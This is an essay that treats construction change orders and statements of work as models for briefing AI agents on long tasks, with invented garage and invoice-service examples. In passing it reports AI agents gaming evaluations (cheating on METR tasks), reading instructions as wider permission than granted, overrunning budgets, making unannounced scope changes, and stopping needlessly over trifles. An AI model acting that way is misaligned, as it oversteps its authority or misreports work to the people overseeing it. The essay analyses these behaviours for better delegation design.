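# Change orders and statements of work as models for delegating long tasks to AI agents

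## Why contracts for long work leave room for change

A statement of work sets out what a contractor will do or deliver for a client, within what limits, and how the client will judge the result. A change order is a written amendment to it, in which both agree on a change in the work and on its effect on price and time. Builders, software firms and consultants use both documents, along with rules on who may ask for a change, how soon a contractor must report one, and what happens when the finished work falls short. People now also give long tasks to AI systems and change their minds partway through. Whether the contractors' procedures would work for those tasks depends a good deal on why the procedures exist.

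Contracts for long work leave room for change because nobody can write down beforehand everything that may happen. Suppose a building project has twenty yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether there is rock under the lawn or whether the client will want more light once the walls are up. These can combine in 2^20 ways, a little over a million. Most of the combinations will never matter, but the person drafting the contract cannot tell which ones will. Even events that everyone foresees take time to write up, and at some point adding another clause is more trouble than it would save. Some facts are no use in a contract because no outsider could check them later. For example, a judge could hardly find out whether the builder took enough care on a particular afternoon.

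Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify the parties' rights, duties and remedies for every possible situation. Lawyers also use the word more narrowly, for an agreement with an important term missing or too vague. Practically every contract is incomplete in the economists' sense, and courts routinely enforce such contracts.

When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the parties can bargain over it then. If they fail to agree, a court can apply a default rule, which is a rule of law that holds unless the parties have agreed otherwise. For instance, where a contract gives no finishing date, courts commonly require the work to be done in a reasonable time. But going to court is slow, and bargaining late can lead to what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a builder has opened up a wall, the client cannot cheaply bring in a competitor, so the builder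 can ask a high price for any addition. The client also has some leverage if the last payment is still outstanding. The parties can instead agree on a procedure before work starts. They then don't need to foresee the particular change, as long as they have settled who may ask for one, who prices it and by when.

### One small building job

Suppose a couple hires a builder to turn their garage into a study in eight weeks for a fixed price of $30,000. The statement of work lists insulation, a new floor, one window and six sockets, and excludes plumbing. It also includes acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished work must meet before the client has to accept it: the wiring passes inspection, the window opens and locks, and the floor is level to within 3 millimetres over 2 metres.

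In week three the couple wants a second window. Their contract lets them change the work without a new contract as long as the change falls within its general scope. A second window does, but a second storey would not. The builder asks for $2,400 and four more days. The window and its fitting account for $1,700. The other $700 is adaptation cost, which is what a change costs beyond the added work itself. Here it covers tearing out finished plasterboard and rebooking the electrician. The couple would have saved most of that $700 if they had asked before work began. Both sides sign a change order that brings the total price to $32,400 and the schedule to eight weeks and four days. They also extend the opening-and-locking condition to the new window.

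Suppose instead that they cannot agree on the price and the plasterer is due the next morning. Under many building contracts, the client may then issue a change directive, an order to carry out a change before the parties agree on price or time. The builder cuts the opening, and they settle the terms later through an equitable adjustment, a correction of price or time that should leave the builder no better or worse off for the change.

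A constructive change is an instruction, interpretation or event that alters the work without a change order. For example, in week five one of the couple asks the electrician, in passing, to run the cables inside the walls instead of along them. The builder risks not being paid for this change if they say nothing, because the contract has a 14-day time bar, a deadline after which they lose any claim for extra money or time.

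In the ninth week the couple tests the room against the acceptance criteria and finds that the second window does not lock. The builder repairs it, the couple accepts the work, and the last payment falls due. If they had gone on holiday and not answered the builder's request for acceptance, they might have been bound by a deemed acceptance clause, which treats work as accepted when the other side does not answer in time.

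### AI agents and the length of their tasks

An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs programs, and chooses its next step based on the results. The older, legal meaning of "agent" is a person with authority to act on someone else's behalf, and calling software an agent does not give it that status.

Researchers usually measure the length of an AI agent's task by how long it would take a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The agent is typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR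 classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers anything above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, so the larger number mainly shows how much the result depends on the rule for judging finished work.

Figures from everyday work are more modest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports estimates that OpenAI published on November 18 about its own researchers. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, AI agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks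 changed over the same months.

The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam uses general benchmark scores to reconstruct a horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80% reliability, for the best models on September 1, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. The exact factor is hard to rely on because it compares an extrapolation with one company's estimate of its own work. It is easier to believe that benchmarks overstate what AI agents can do in real work, because METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

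For change orders, how well METR's test tasks are specified matters more than how long they take. The tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, which is about as close to a complete contract as work gets. A long time horizon on such tasks is therefore poor evidence that an AI agent can cope with a client who revises the request partway through. However, METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems, which is closer to construction work.

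METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on work that a program can check but remained weaker on work that calls for judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Acting on a client's half-formed second thought is probably more like that task than like a coding problem that comes with its own tests.

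### How people delegate today

Most delegation to AI agents involves few formal documents. A user writes a prompt and sets permissions, which determine what the agent may access or change and which actions need approval. The user then sends messages as the work proceeds.

The best data on this come from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each step to interrupting when they have something to say. This is already a large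 part of some people's working life, with average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week according to a later Anthropic analysis.

Longer tasks often need human steering. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks in the preceding six months that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The figure does not separate corrections of the AI agent's mistakes from new requirements. Building contracts depend on this distinction because the builder normally bears the cost of a mistake, while the client pays for a new requirement.

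In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that existing delegation methods rely on simple heuristics and cannot adapt when circumstances change. They want delegation to include a transfer of authority and responsibility, with clear roles and boundaries. They also warn that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, because of sycophancy and a bias toward following instructions. An agent asked for a change may therefore start work immediately, whereas a builder asked to add a second window would first quote a price.

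Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have already argued that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete in much the same way as contracts. The practical question is which contract procedures could govern a change in an AI agent's task, and which work only because the contractor can earn and owe money.

### The vendor contract and the brief

Two relations are easily confused here. One is the commercial contract between a customer and the vendor that sells access to the AI agent. Both are legal persons. They agree on terms such as fees, data handling and liability, and either can sue the other.

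The other relation, between a user and the AI agent, is based on a written brief that gives the agent its instructions, limits and success conditions for one task. The agent is not a party to a contract, has no money of its own and cannot owe damages. If it oversteps a limit in the brief, whether the user has a claim against the vendor depends on the vendor contract, which the two companies probably signed long before anyone wrote the brief.

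A signed change order between people both instructs the worker and amends their contract. When a user asks an AI agent for more in the middle of a task, the request changes the brief but not the contract with the vendor. If the vendor charges by usage, the bill grows, and the sums can be considerable. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices.

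A consulting firm that uses an AI agent for a client's work has to keep track of its contract with the client as well as the agent's brief. When the client signs a change order, the agent's task stays the same until someone at the firm rewrites the brief.

### A change to an invoice service

In a second example, also invented and with invented figures, an AI agent takes the builder's place. A client asks the agent to move its invoice service, a program that stores and sends out its bills, to a new database. The written brief contains an estimate of $400 for the whole task and a hard cap of $600, at which the agent must stop unless the client raises it. After the agent has spent $250, the client asks for invoices in two currencies.

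At that point, $150 of the estimate and $350 of the cap remain. The client may see the second currency as a detail of the move, while a contractor would be tempted to call it a separate job. Some invoices may already be in the new database with no currency attached, and the client hasn't said whether those should be relabelled. If the brief defined success as every record in the new database matching the old one, that test no longer fits the work. The addition may well fit under the $600 cap, but nobody has asked the AI agent for a new estimate. If it doesn't fit, the client might not find out until spending reaches $590.

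## The statement of work and the written brief for an AI agent

A fuller brief would have spared the client with the invoice service some of the trouble over the second currency. Clients who hire people have long written such briefs as statements of work. Layouts differ, but most contain an objective, deliverables, exclusions, assumptions, the client's duties, a schedule and acceptance criteria.

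### The parts and the disputes they prevent

The objective states what the client wants the work for, which helps settle details that nobody wrote down. The couple with the garage wants a study, so the builder would struggle to justify putting all six sockets behind the door. An objective is a poor basis for claiming extras, though, because almost any addition would improve a study.

Deliverables are the things the contractor must hand over, such as the floor and the six sockets. The list prevents an argument about whether the price includes a seventh socket. It helps less with work related to the listed items. Laying the floor might mean moving a water pipe, and the couple could reasonably think that "a new floor" includes that. The statement of work excludes plumbing, so they know before they sign that the price doesn't cover moving the pipe.

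Assumptions are conditions that the price depends on and that nobody has fully checked. Suppose the builder's price assumes a dry concrete slab. If the slab is damp, the builder can cite the assumption and ask for more money. Without that assumption, the couple would insist on the fixed price, and they might well win.

Listing the client's duties, such as emptying the garage and choosing the flooring by week two, prevents a dispute over who caused a delay. The schedule sets the date from which both sides measure the delay. Two honest people can disagree about whether a floor is level, so the acceptance criteria specify a deviation of no more than 3 millimetres over 2 metres.

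These parts also determine what counts as a change. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, describes the statement of work as the baseline for measuring progress and later changes to the contract. If the document lists one window, a second window is clearly a change, but if the promise had been "good daylight", the couple could say they had already paid for the second window.

Much of the advice in the US Department of Defense's *Handbook for Preparation of Statement of Work (SOW)* (1996) is therefore about wording. Writers should avoid "any", "as required", "support" and "including but not limited to", because these phrases leave unclear how much work the contractor must do. In one case from the handbook, an engineer wanted contractors to repair and repaint a damaged roof edge but wrote only "match existing". The contractors matched the metal strip but refused to paint it,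 and the inspector had to agree with them.

A precise document can be short. The Army's 1908 requirements for the Wright brothers' flying machine fit on one page and were easy to test. The machine had to carry 350 pounds for 125 miles and keep up 40 miles per hour in still air. By comparison, the 1986 requirements for the Advanced Tactical Fighter took 85 pages.

Other advice in the handbook would suit an AI agent's brief almost unchanged. Each numbered paragraph should contain one task, so that people can price it and refer to it separately. Writers should name the exact version of any document they rely on, keep background apart from orders, and state each requirement only once, since two versions may conflict. Partly for that reason, defence contracts put delivery dates and acceptance criteria in sections outside the statement of work. The seven parts don't have to share a document as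 long as both sides can find them. The current edition, listed in SAI Global's *MIL-HDBK-245 Revision E* (2021), defines the statement of work more broadly, to include the standards for judging whether the contractor met the requirements.

### Three government forms

US federal agencies choose among three forms of work description, which differ in how much the client decides in advance. For office cleaning, a statement of work in the narrow sense prescribes tasks, such as mopping the hall every evening and emptying the bins by seven. A performance work statement prescribes results, so it might require that the hall floor have no visible dirt at eight in the morning. A statement of objectives gives only a goal, such as offices fit for staff and visitors, and bidders propose how to reach it.

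The US government's *A Practical Guide to Improving Procurement Outcomes with the Right Requirements Document* recommends a statement of work for jobs that have to follow a set method or fit in with other people's work. It recommends a performance work statement for services whose quality the client can measure, and a statement of objectives for clear goals that bidders could reach in several ways.

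Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *37.602 Performance work statement* (2026), agencies must, as far as practicable, describe work by its required results rather than by the method or number of hours. A statement of objectives must include at least a purpose, a scope or mission, the period and place of performance, background, performance objectives and any operating constraints. It never becomes part of the contract, but bidders use it to write a performance work statement, which binds both sides once it is in the contract. Wakeman (2026), in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*, reported in June that the government's rewrite of the regulation had reached formal rulemaking. The new text on service contracts, in *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the preference for results over methods.

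In practice the forms overlap. The Department of Defense advises leaving "how to" out of a statement of work, but spelling out the sequence of an analysis wherever the sequence matters. Arrowood, in *Know What You're Writing*, warns buyers that mixing elements of the forms often leads to confusion, questions and protests.

People who brief AI agents face the same choice. One user lists which files to edit and in what order. Another supplies tests that the result must pass. A third states a goal, asks the agent for a plan and approves it before work starts, much as an agency does with a statement of objectives.

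According to the government guide, a performance work statement prescribes results and lets the contractor decide how to do the work, which shifts risk to the contractor. That advantage depends on the contractor having money at stake. A firm on a fixed price loses money if it picks a slow method, but when an AI agent picks one and the vendor charges by usage, the client pays for the extra usage. A brief that leaves the method open therefore needs a spending limit even more than a detailed one does.

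Government clients also have less freedom to direct contractors during the work. Federal agencies may not buy personal services unless a statute allows it, and under the rewritten rules in *FAR Overhaul*, relatively continuous supervision of a contractor's staff is a frequent sign that an agency is buying them. So the statement of work has to include most of what the contractor needs to know. A user who is watching an AI agent can write a less detailed brief and correct the agent by message. If the agent will run overnight, the brief needs to be closer to a contract in detail.

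### Master agreements and instruction files

Companies that use the same contractor repeatedly often sign a master agreement, which sets terms such as confidentiality, payment and liability for all their dealings. A short work order then describes each job. This saves both sides from renegotiating these terms every time, and lets the client buy a long project in stages by issuing one order after another.

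Users of coding agents divide their instructions in a similar way. A file in the project, often named AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions, such as how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone. The AI agent reads the file when it starts, so the prompt only has to describe the task.

However, both parties must normally agree to amend a master agreement, while anyone with permission to edit the project can change an instruction file. In some set-ups, this includes the AI agent. An edit made halfway through a long task may not reach an agent that has already read the file. Under the handbook's rule about exact versions, the brief would name the version of the instruction file, so the client could find out later which rules applied. The brief should also state which document prevails if they conflict, as master agreements usually do.

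### Contracts designed for AI agents

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes a more formal brief for an AI agent, a delegation contract with four parts. The task comprises the objective, scope, exclusions and success criteria. Authority covers the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the actions it must not take. The work package contains the finished work the agent returns, along with evidence such as test results and known limitations. The acceptance context establishes who reviews the work and by what criteria. Authority gets more attention here than in most statements of work, probably because a builder already knows many of the limits, such as leaving the neighbours' wall alone.

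Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, concentrate on spending. They open with a case from late 2025, in which two AI agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

- I and O are the permitted inputs and required outputs.
- S is the set of skills and tools that the AI agent may use.
- R is a budget for each resource, such as money, searches or tokens (the units of text that models read and write).
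- T is the time allowed.
- Φ is a list of success criteria, each with a weight.
- Ψ is a list of events that end the contract whether or not the work has succeeded.

The AI agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met total at least a threshold θ. If the client chooses the weights and threshold carelessly, an agent can fulfil the contract without meeting an essential criterion. Suppose the invoice client gives a weight of 0.5 to copying every invoice, 0.3 to passing the tests and 0.2 to leaving the old database untouched, and sets θ at 0.8. An agent that copies every invoice and passes the tests fulfils the contract even if it has damaged the old database. When the weights add up to 1, the agent has to meet a criterion of weight w only if θ is greater than 1 − w.

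If an AI agent passes parts of the job to other agents, their combined budgets may not exceed its own. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve. Under the $600 cap, a 10% reserve would leave $540 to divide.

An AI agent can exceed even a hard cap, because the cost of a model call is known only after the call ends. An agent that has spent $590 and makes one $25 call ends up at $615. This happened in one of Ye and Tan's trials, where an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. They report no violations of the rule on dividing budgets in 50 trials, including this one, but that result covers only the amounts allocated, not the amounts spent.

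In a test with 70 programming problems, average use fell by 90% with the limits, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9% with limits and 60.0% without, a difference of five problems, which is too small to rule out chance. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision, while the others had up to six, so the test can't separate the effect of the token budget from that of fewer attempts. On 50 logic puzzles, the success rate rose from 70% in the most hurried mode to 86% in the most generous one, so tight limits can evidently reduce quality somewhat.

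Ye and Tan's contracts begin as drafts, become active, and end as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. There is no state for an amended contract, which is the main gap for a client who changes the task. To add a second currency, the invoice client would have to terminate the first contract and draft another with the remaining $350 as its budget.

Tomašev and colleagues want the client and the worker to agree before work starts on how to verify each requirement, what penalties follow a breach, how often the worker reports, who may see private data and how much freedom the worker has. A smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically, would enforce these terms. The terms should also protect the worker, with compensation if the client cancels and a right to renegotiate them after unforeseen external events. If nobody can check a piece of work, the client should keep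 dividing it until somebody can check each part. Short, routine, low-stakes tasks may skip the procedure, because drawing up the contract could cost more than the task is worth.

The proposal is a design with no experiment to support it, and some of it assumes the worker earns an income. For example, cancellation pay compensates a contractor for turning down other jobs, which an AI agent has not done. The client still needs to settle what happens on cancellation, but the useful term is the one that specifies what state the agent must leave the work in.

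### Testing whether a written contract helps

Schmalbach also ran a pilot experiment on delegation contracts. The test project was a web program of about 600 lines with planted faults and gaps. The experiment used ten tasks, two each of repairing failing tests, correcting faulty input checks, adding missing tests, tidying code and updating documentation. Two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, both since superseded, did each task once from an ordinary, well-written request and once from a contract with headings for objective, exclusions, authority, tests, evidence and acceptance criteria. Sonnet then repeated the whole set, making 60 runs in 30 matched pairs. Four more runs added a compulsory template for the final report, for a total of 64.

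Software ran checks on the results that the AI agents never saw. When the task was to write tests, for example, the checker broke the program on purpose to check whether the new tests would fail. Three reviewers, all copies of Sonnet 4.6, then scored each result without being shown which instructions the agent had received, for a total of 192 reviews.

| Average over the 30 pairs | Ordinary request | Written contract |
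|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of evidence (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Keeping to the scope (1–5) | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Reports that gave reasons for each changed file | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that stated known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Tokens per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Seconds per run | 32.7 | 45.2 |

All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, and no AI agent touched a file outside its task. The contracts improved the reports, raising evidence scores by 0.83 points on average, with gains in 22 of the 30 pairs and losses in none. Runs with contracts also used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer. Scores for keeping to the scope fell slightly because of only four pairs, in which reviewers sometimes counted extra tests as work the client hadn't asked for. All four agents given the compulsory template wrote a section on remaining risks, which no agent in the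 60 paired runs did.

Since every run succeeded, the pilot can't show whether a contract prevents mistakes or keeps an AI agent within its authority. The average run took less than a minute, far shorter than a task that lasts a day. The request and the contract also described the same task, so the comparison reveals little about the harm from a missing assumption or exclusion. No client changed the task partway through.

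Another weakness is that the reviewers were models from the same family as the agents they judged, so they may be biased towards the kind of report that such models write. An AI assistant from that family also ran the study and drafted the paper. The set-up favoured the contract, which asked for evidence that the reviewers then scored. Nobody measured whether human reviewers would work faster or catch more errors with the fuller reports. The simplest and most convincing result is that the agents usually supplied a section when the instructions asked for it and seldom did so otherwise.

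### A brief for the invoice service

A brief for the invoice task, before any talk of a second currency, could run as follows.

1. **Objective.** Move the invoice service to the new database without changing what customers receive.
2. **Deliverables.** A copy of every existing invoice in the new database; the service's code, working with that database; and a report with the changed files and the reason for each change, test results, known limitations and remaining risks.
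3. **Exclusions.** No new features, such as extra currencies, layouts or tax rules. No changes to other programs.
4. **Assumptions.** All invoices are in one currency. No other program writes to the old database. If either assumption proves false, stop and ask.
5. **Authority.** You may read the old database, write to the new one and edit the invoice service's code. Do not alter the old database or send anything to customers.
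6. **Client's duties.** The client provides access and a set of test invoices before work starts, and answers questions within one working day.
7. **Schedule and spending.** Copy the invoices first, report, and then change the code. The estimate is $400. Report as soon as you expect to exceed it, and do not begin a step that could take spending past $600.
8. **Acceptance criteria.** Every record in the new database matches the old one. The existing tests pass. The test invoices come out the same from both databases.
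9. **Cancellation.** If the client cancels, stop, leave the old database in service and list what you have copied.

The request for a second currency conflicts with items 3 and 4, and the client would also have to rewrite item 8. The client can still ask for it, but the exclusion identifies it as a change to the task that the $400 estimate did not include. An AI agent told only to "move the invoice service to the new database" would have to work this out for itself, and might add a currency column without telling the client.

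## Who may order a change, and how large it may be

Even if the second currency counts as a change, the client may not be entitled to insist on it, and the AI agent may need to wait before starting on it. In building contracts, both points depend on who has agreed to the change and whether it costs money.

### Three ways to change a building contract

The American Institute of Architects' general conditions for building contracts, A201 (AIA, 2017), provide three ways to change the work after signing. Each requires agreement from a different set of people.

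| | Who must agree | Price and time | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change order | Client, contractor and architect | Settled in the document | Carry out the change |
| Change directive | Client and architect | Still open | Start promptly, and accept or dispute the proposed way of pricing it |
| Minor change | Architect alone | No effect | Carry it out, unless it would cost money or time |

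*Construction Change Directives vs. Change Orders*, a guide from AIA Contract Documents, which publishes both forms, advises clients to use a change order whenever work can pause long enough for the parties to agree on terms. A construction change directive is for work that can't wait, such as when a crew finds something unexpected while digging. A contractor's refusal to start can be a breach of contract. If the parties can't agree on the adjustment afterwards, the architect determines it.

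If a contractor thinks the architect's order for a minor change will affect the price or the finishing date, they must notify the architect and must not start the work. A contractor who goes ahead without notice loses any claim to more money or time. The law firm Amundsen Davis warned that this duty to refuse could have a huge effect on a project's progress, and presumed that a refused order would go to dispute resolution or come back as a change directive.

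A contractor must stop if an architect alone orders even a small change that costs money, because the architect has no power to spend the client's money. Once the client signs a directive, the contractor must proceed with even a large change, because the client knows that a bill will follow.

Parties sometimes rewrite these rules. An altered copy of the AIA's *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017) in the city files of South Bend, Indiana, also lets the client order minor changes alone. One clause requires only the client's signature on a directive, but another still requires the architect's agreement. A contractor who received a directive without the architect's signature would have to guess whether it was valid.

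### One officer's order

US federal construction contracts give the power to order changes to one person, the contracting officer, who can bind the agency. Paragraph (a) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.243-4 Changes* lets the officer change the work at any time by written order, within the general scope of the contract. The order can alter the specifications, the method of work, or the property and services that the government supplies, and it can require the contractor to work faster. The power lasts until final payment, according to *Contract Changes*, an outline by the law firm Ward & Berry.

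The contracting officer also makes the equitable adjustment, so there is no architect between the two sides. A contractor who thinks the adjustment is too low can dispute it, but the regulation's *Subpart 43.2* requires the contractor to keep working under the changed contract in the meantime. This requirement guards against the hold-up problem.

The duty has one exception, which fits AI agents well. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays the contractor's actual costs up to a limit, and the contractor doesn't have to work past that limit. The Department of Energy's *Part 43* (2025), model text from the rewrite of the regulation, includes a clause under which the limit rises only when a written modification states the new figure, even if the agency has ordered a change. Under the same text, officers are to price changes before signing them where possible, and to negotiate at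 least a ceiling if an expensive change is too urgent for that.

A client whose vendor charges by usage is in much the same position as the agency, so asking for invoices in two currencies would not raise the $600 cap, however plainly the client wanted them, unless the client also wrote down a new number.

### The outer limit

"General scope" is a vague limit, and the Department of Energy's text doesn't clarify it. Its construction clause permits changes "within the scope of the contract", omitting the word "general". Other passages in the same document still say "general scope", so the shorter phrase was probably meant to simplify the wording without changing the limit.

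Lawyers call a change beyond that limit a cardinal change. An agency that orders one breaches the contract, and the contractor may refuse the work or claim damages. In *Wunderlich Contracting Co. v. United States* (1965), the builders of a federal hospital argued that the government had made so many changes that it had broken the contract. The Court of Claims disagreed, because the builders had built essentially the hospital they had agreed to build. It held that there was no exact formula for identifying a cardinal change, and that courts have to consider the size and kind of the changes and their cumulative effect on the whole project.

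A change can be cardinal even if the finished building matches the plans. In *Edward R. Marden Corp. v. United States* (1971), an aircraft hangar collapsed during construction, and the contractor blamed the government's specifications. The same court accepted that having to rebuild it could be a cardinal change, even though the contractor would be building the same hangar again.

A court applies these factors long after the event, so refusing a change is risky. A contractor who stops work over a supposed cardinal change is in breach if the court later finds that the change was within the general scope.

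Much of this doctrine protects contractors from having to do jobs they never priced. An AI agent doesn't need that protection, so a client who abandons the invoice move and asks for a payroll program instead does not wrong the agent. The switch does put the client at risk, because the estimate, permissions and acceptance criteria were all set for the old task.

The courts' factors are still useful for spotting when a brief is out of date. Cumulative effect matters most here, because people tend to send an AI agent many small requests. Ten requests may each look minor compared with the previous message but together amount to a different program. An agent should therefore compare each request with the last brief the client approved.

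### A three-level rule for AI agents

The building contract's three instruments suggest a rule that a client could put in a brief.

1. Proceed and log. The message clarifies the task or changes the order or method of work. The deliverables, exclusions, permissions and acceptance criteria stay the same, and the agent still expects to finish within the estimate. It carries on and records the message and its response.
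2. Proceed within the cap and report. The request adds work or takes the forecast past the estimate, but it conflicts with nothing in the brief. The client could also undo the result. The agent sends a new estimate and carries on as long as the expected total stays under the cap.
3. Stop for a new brief. The request conflicts with an exclusion, an assumption or an acceptance criterion, needs a new permission, would take spending past the cap, or has effects that the client could not undo. The agent leaves the requested change alone and asks the client to amend the brief.

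The first level is based on the minor change, including its test of whether the change costs anything. The second is a change directive with a ceiling. At the third, the client must settle the terms before the agent makes the change, as in a change order.

If the client asks the agent to copy the oldest invoices first, that is level one. Asking for a list of unpaid invoices in the final report is level two, since the list is extra work that the brief doesn't rule out.

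The second currency belongs at level three because it conflicts with the full brief, even if it takes little work to add. The new brief has to specify what happens to the old invoices and what counts as a match once each record has a currency.

The client should also check that the budget covers the change. If the original work is still expected to cost $400, the cap leaves $200 for the second currency and everything else it affects. If the agent forecasts more than $200 for the change, the new brief also needs a higher cap.

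While it waits, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the currency, such as moving customers' addresses. A201 similarly limits a contractor who has asked for proof that the client can pay for an expensive change. Until the proof arrives, the contractor may stop only the part of the work that the change affects.

The rule depends on how detailed the brief is. If the brief had contained only an objective, an estimate and a cap, the second currency could have passed as level two.

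It is also stricter than a building contract. A second currency, like a second window, almost certainly falls within the general scope, so a human contractor who received a directive would have to start work. Contracts impose that duty because stopping is expensive and somebody can correct the price afterwards. An AI agent has no idle crew, and the money it spends goes to the vendor, with no architect to adjust the bill later. The client and the agent also have no price dispute that a duty to proceed would need to override.

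An agent that reaches level three at midnight and stops may lose the whole night while the client sleeps. If it stops over trifles, the client will probably remove the rule that makes it stop. One way to avoid this is to grant some authority in advance. For example, the brief could let the agent add tests or report sections costing up to $50 without asking. The grant should be specific. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them.

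Another weakness of level two is that it relies on the agent's forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the client bears the loss, though the hard cap limits it.

### Argus and Apodex

Two systems from 2026 already keep a record of what the task is and have rules for revising it. Argus mostly revises a task because of what it finds during the work, while the rules in Apodex 1.1 concern messages from the user.

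The Argus Team's *Argus* (2026) describes a system for projects that run for days. Language models fill four roles: a Manager holds the objective, a Planner divides the work, an Engineer does it and a Reviewer checks it. The paper writes the task at step t as K_t = (ι, o_t, c_t, v_t). The client's standing intent, ι, must stay the same, but the current objective o, the known constraints c and the verification criteria v can change as evidence comes in. A proposed version K′ replaces the old one only if it has supporting evidence, a recorded review outcome, and a decision by the operator or the Manager. The paper calls this step ManagerAdmit, a label for several procedures in the software.

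In practice, the Manager may freely revise exclusions, recorded ambiguities, and clauses that interpret what the user meant. It needs confirmation to change the objective or a precisely worded clause, and the software rejects the revision unless the confirmation covers exactly the clauses being changed.

Exclusions seem to be in the wrong tier, because Argus's rule would let the Manager delete the invoice brief's exclusion of extra currencies as a matter of interpretation. That limit would be safer in the requirement that every record match, provided that the software treats the requirement as a precise clause.

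Confirmation also does not have to come from a person. In one project, Argus was writing a research paper on image-reading models that describe things that aren't there. After Argus had turned back seven times from weak methods or incomplete comparisons, the Planner proposed that it stop looking for a method that worked and report the negative results. The Manager approved, and Argus then tested five methods on three benchmarks. This may well have been good science, but a consultant hired to find a working method would need the client's signature before delivering a study of failures. Here the Manager approved the Planner's proposal, and both are on the contractor's side.

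The Argus Team points out that an agent which drops its target may have learned that the target was wrong, or may have failed and made excuses. Because the finished product looks the same either way, the team insists on recorded evidence. The project records show that Argus can revise a target and keep the reasons, but they don't show that clients would have agreed with the revisions.

Argus has also had the opposite problem. In one verification task, the Planner prescribed an approach and the Reviewer later found a more direct one. The Reviewer had no authority to change the assignment, so the Planner's approach stayed in place. The paper's remedy is to make limits on authority hard to change and technical plans easy to discard. The three-level rule makes the same division by putting changes of method at level one.

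The Apodex Team's *Apodex 1.1* (2026) defines a "task contract" that includes an objective, a budget and a delivery contract, which sets out what the system must deliver and how the result will be judged. The objective and delivery contract are fixed within a task contract. A message about evidence, priorities or method does not change them, but the system updates its list of jobs and tells any affected agents. A message that materially changes the objective, deliverables or acceptance terms opens a new task contract, which can reuse files that are still valid.

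The second currency would open a new contract in Apodex. In Argus it would need a confirmed revision of the existing one, at least for the objective and any precise clauses. Argus is closer to a change order, since one agreement accumulates amendments, while Apodex is closer to treating every large change as a new job. A new contract makes it easy to see which terms apply now, but our invoice client would want to know whether it starts with the remaining $350 or a fresh $600. The budget is part of the contract, but changing it does not trigger a new one.

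"Materially" is also about as vague as "general scope". The Apodex Team trained its model on examples of corrections, new files, altered deadlines, cancellations and unrelated questions to teach it what each message affects. That should help with common cases, but no court corrects the model when it mistakes a new objective for a clarification.

### Several people giving instructions

In a large organisation, many people might tell a contractor what to do, and federal agencies have strict rules about this. *43.102 Policy* allows only contracting officers to modify a contract. Other officials may not encourage extra work or act as if they could approve it. Under a Commerce Department clause, *1352.201-70 Contracting Officer's Authority*, the contractor gets no adjustment for a change directed by anyone other than the contracting officer.

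Some flexibility is possible. The Department of Energy's model text has an optional clause that lets the contracting officer appoint representatives in writing, with a copy to the contractor. The parties must promptly put the representatives' directions in writing, and the officer must promptly cancel any that exceed their authority. (Orders from people with no such appointment lead to problems of notice, which have rules of their own.)

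Contractors check who is giving an order because obeying the wrong person can cost them money, but an AI agent faces no such loss. The client therefore has to build the check into the brief, and preferably into software too. The invoice brief could name a colleague in accounts who may answer questions about layout, but reserve decisions about the cap, the exclusions and the acceptance criteria for the client. If the colleague asked for a second currency, the agent would pass the request to the client and keep working.

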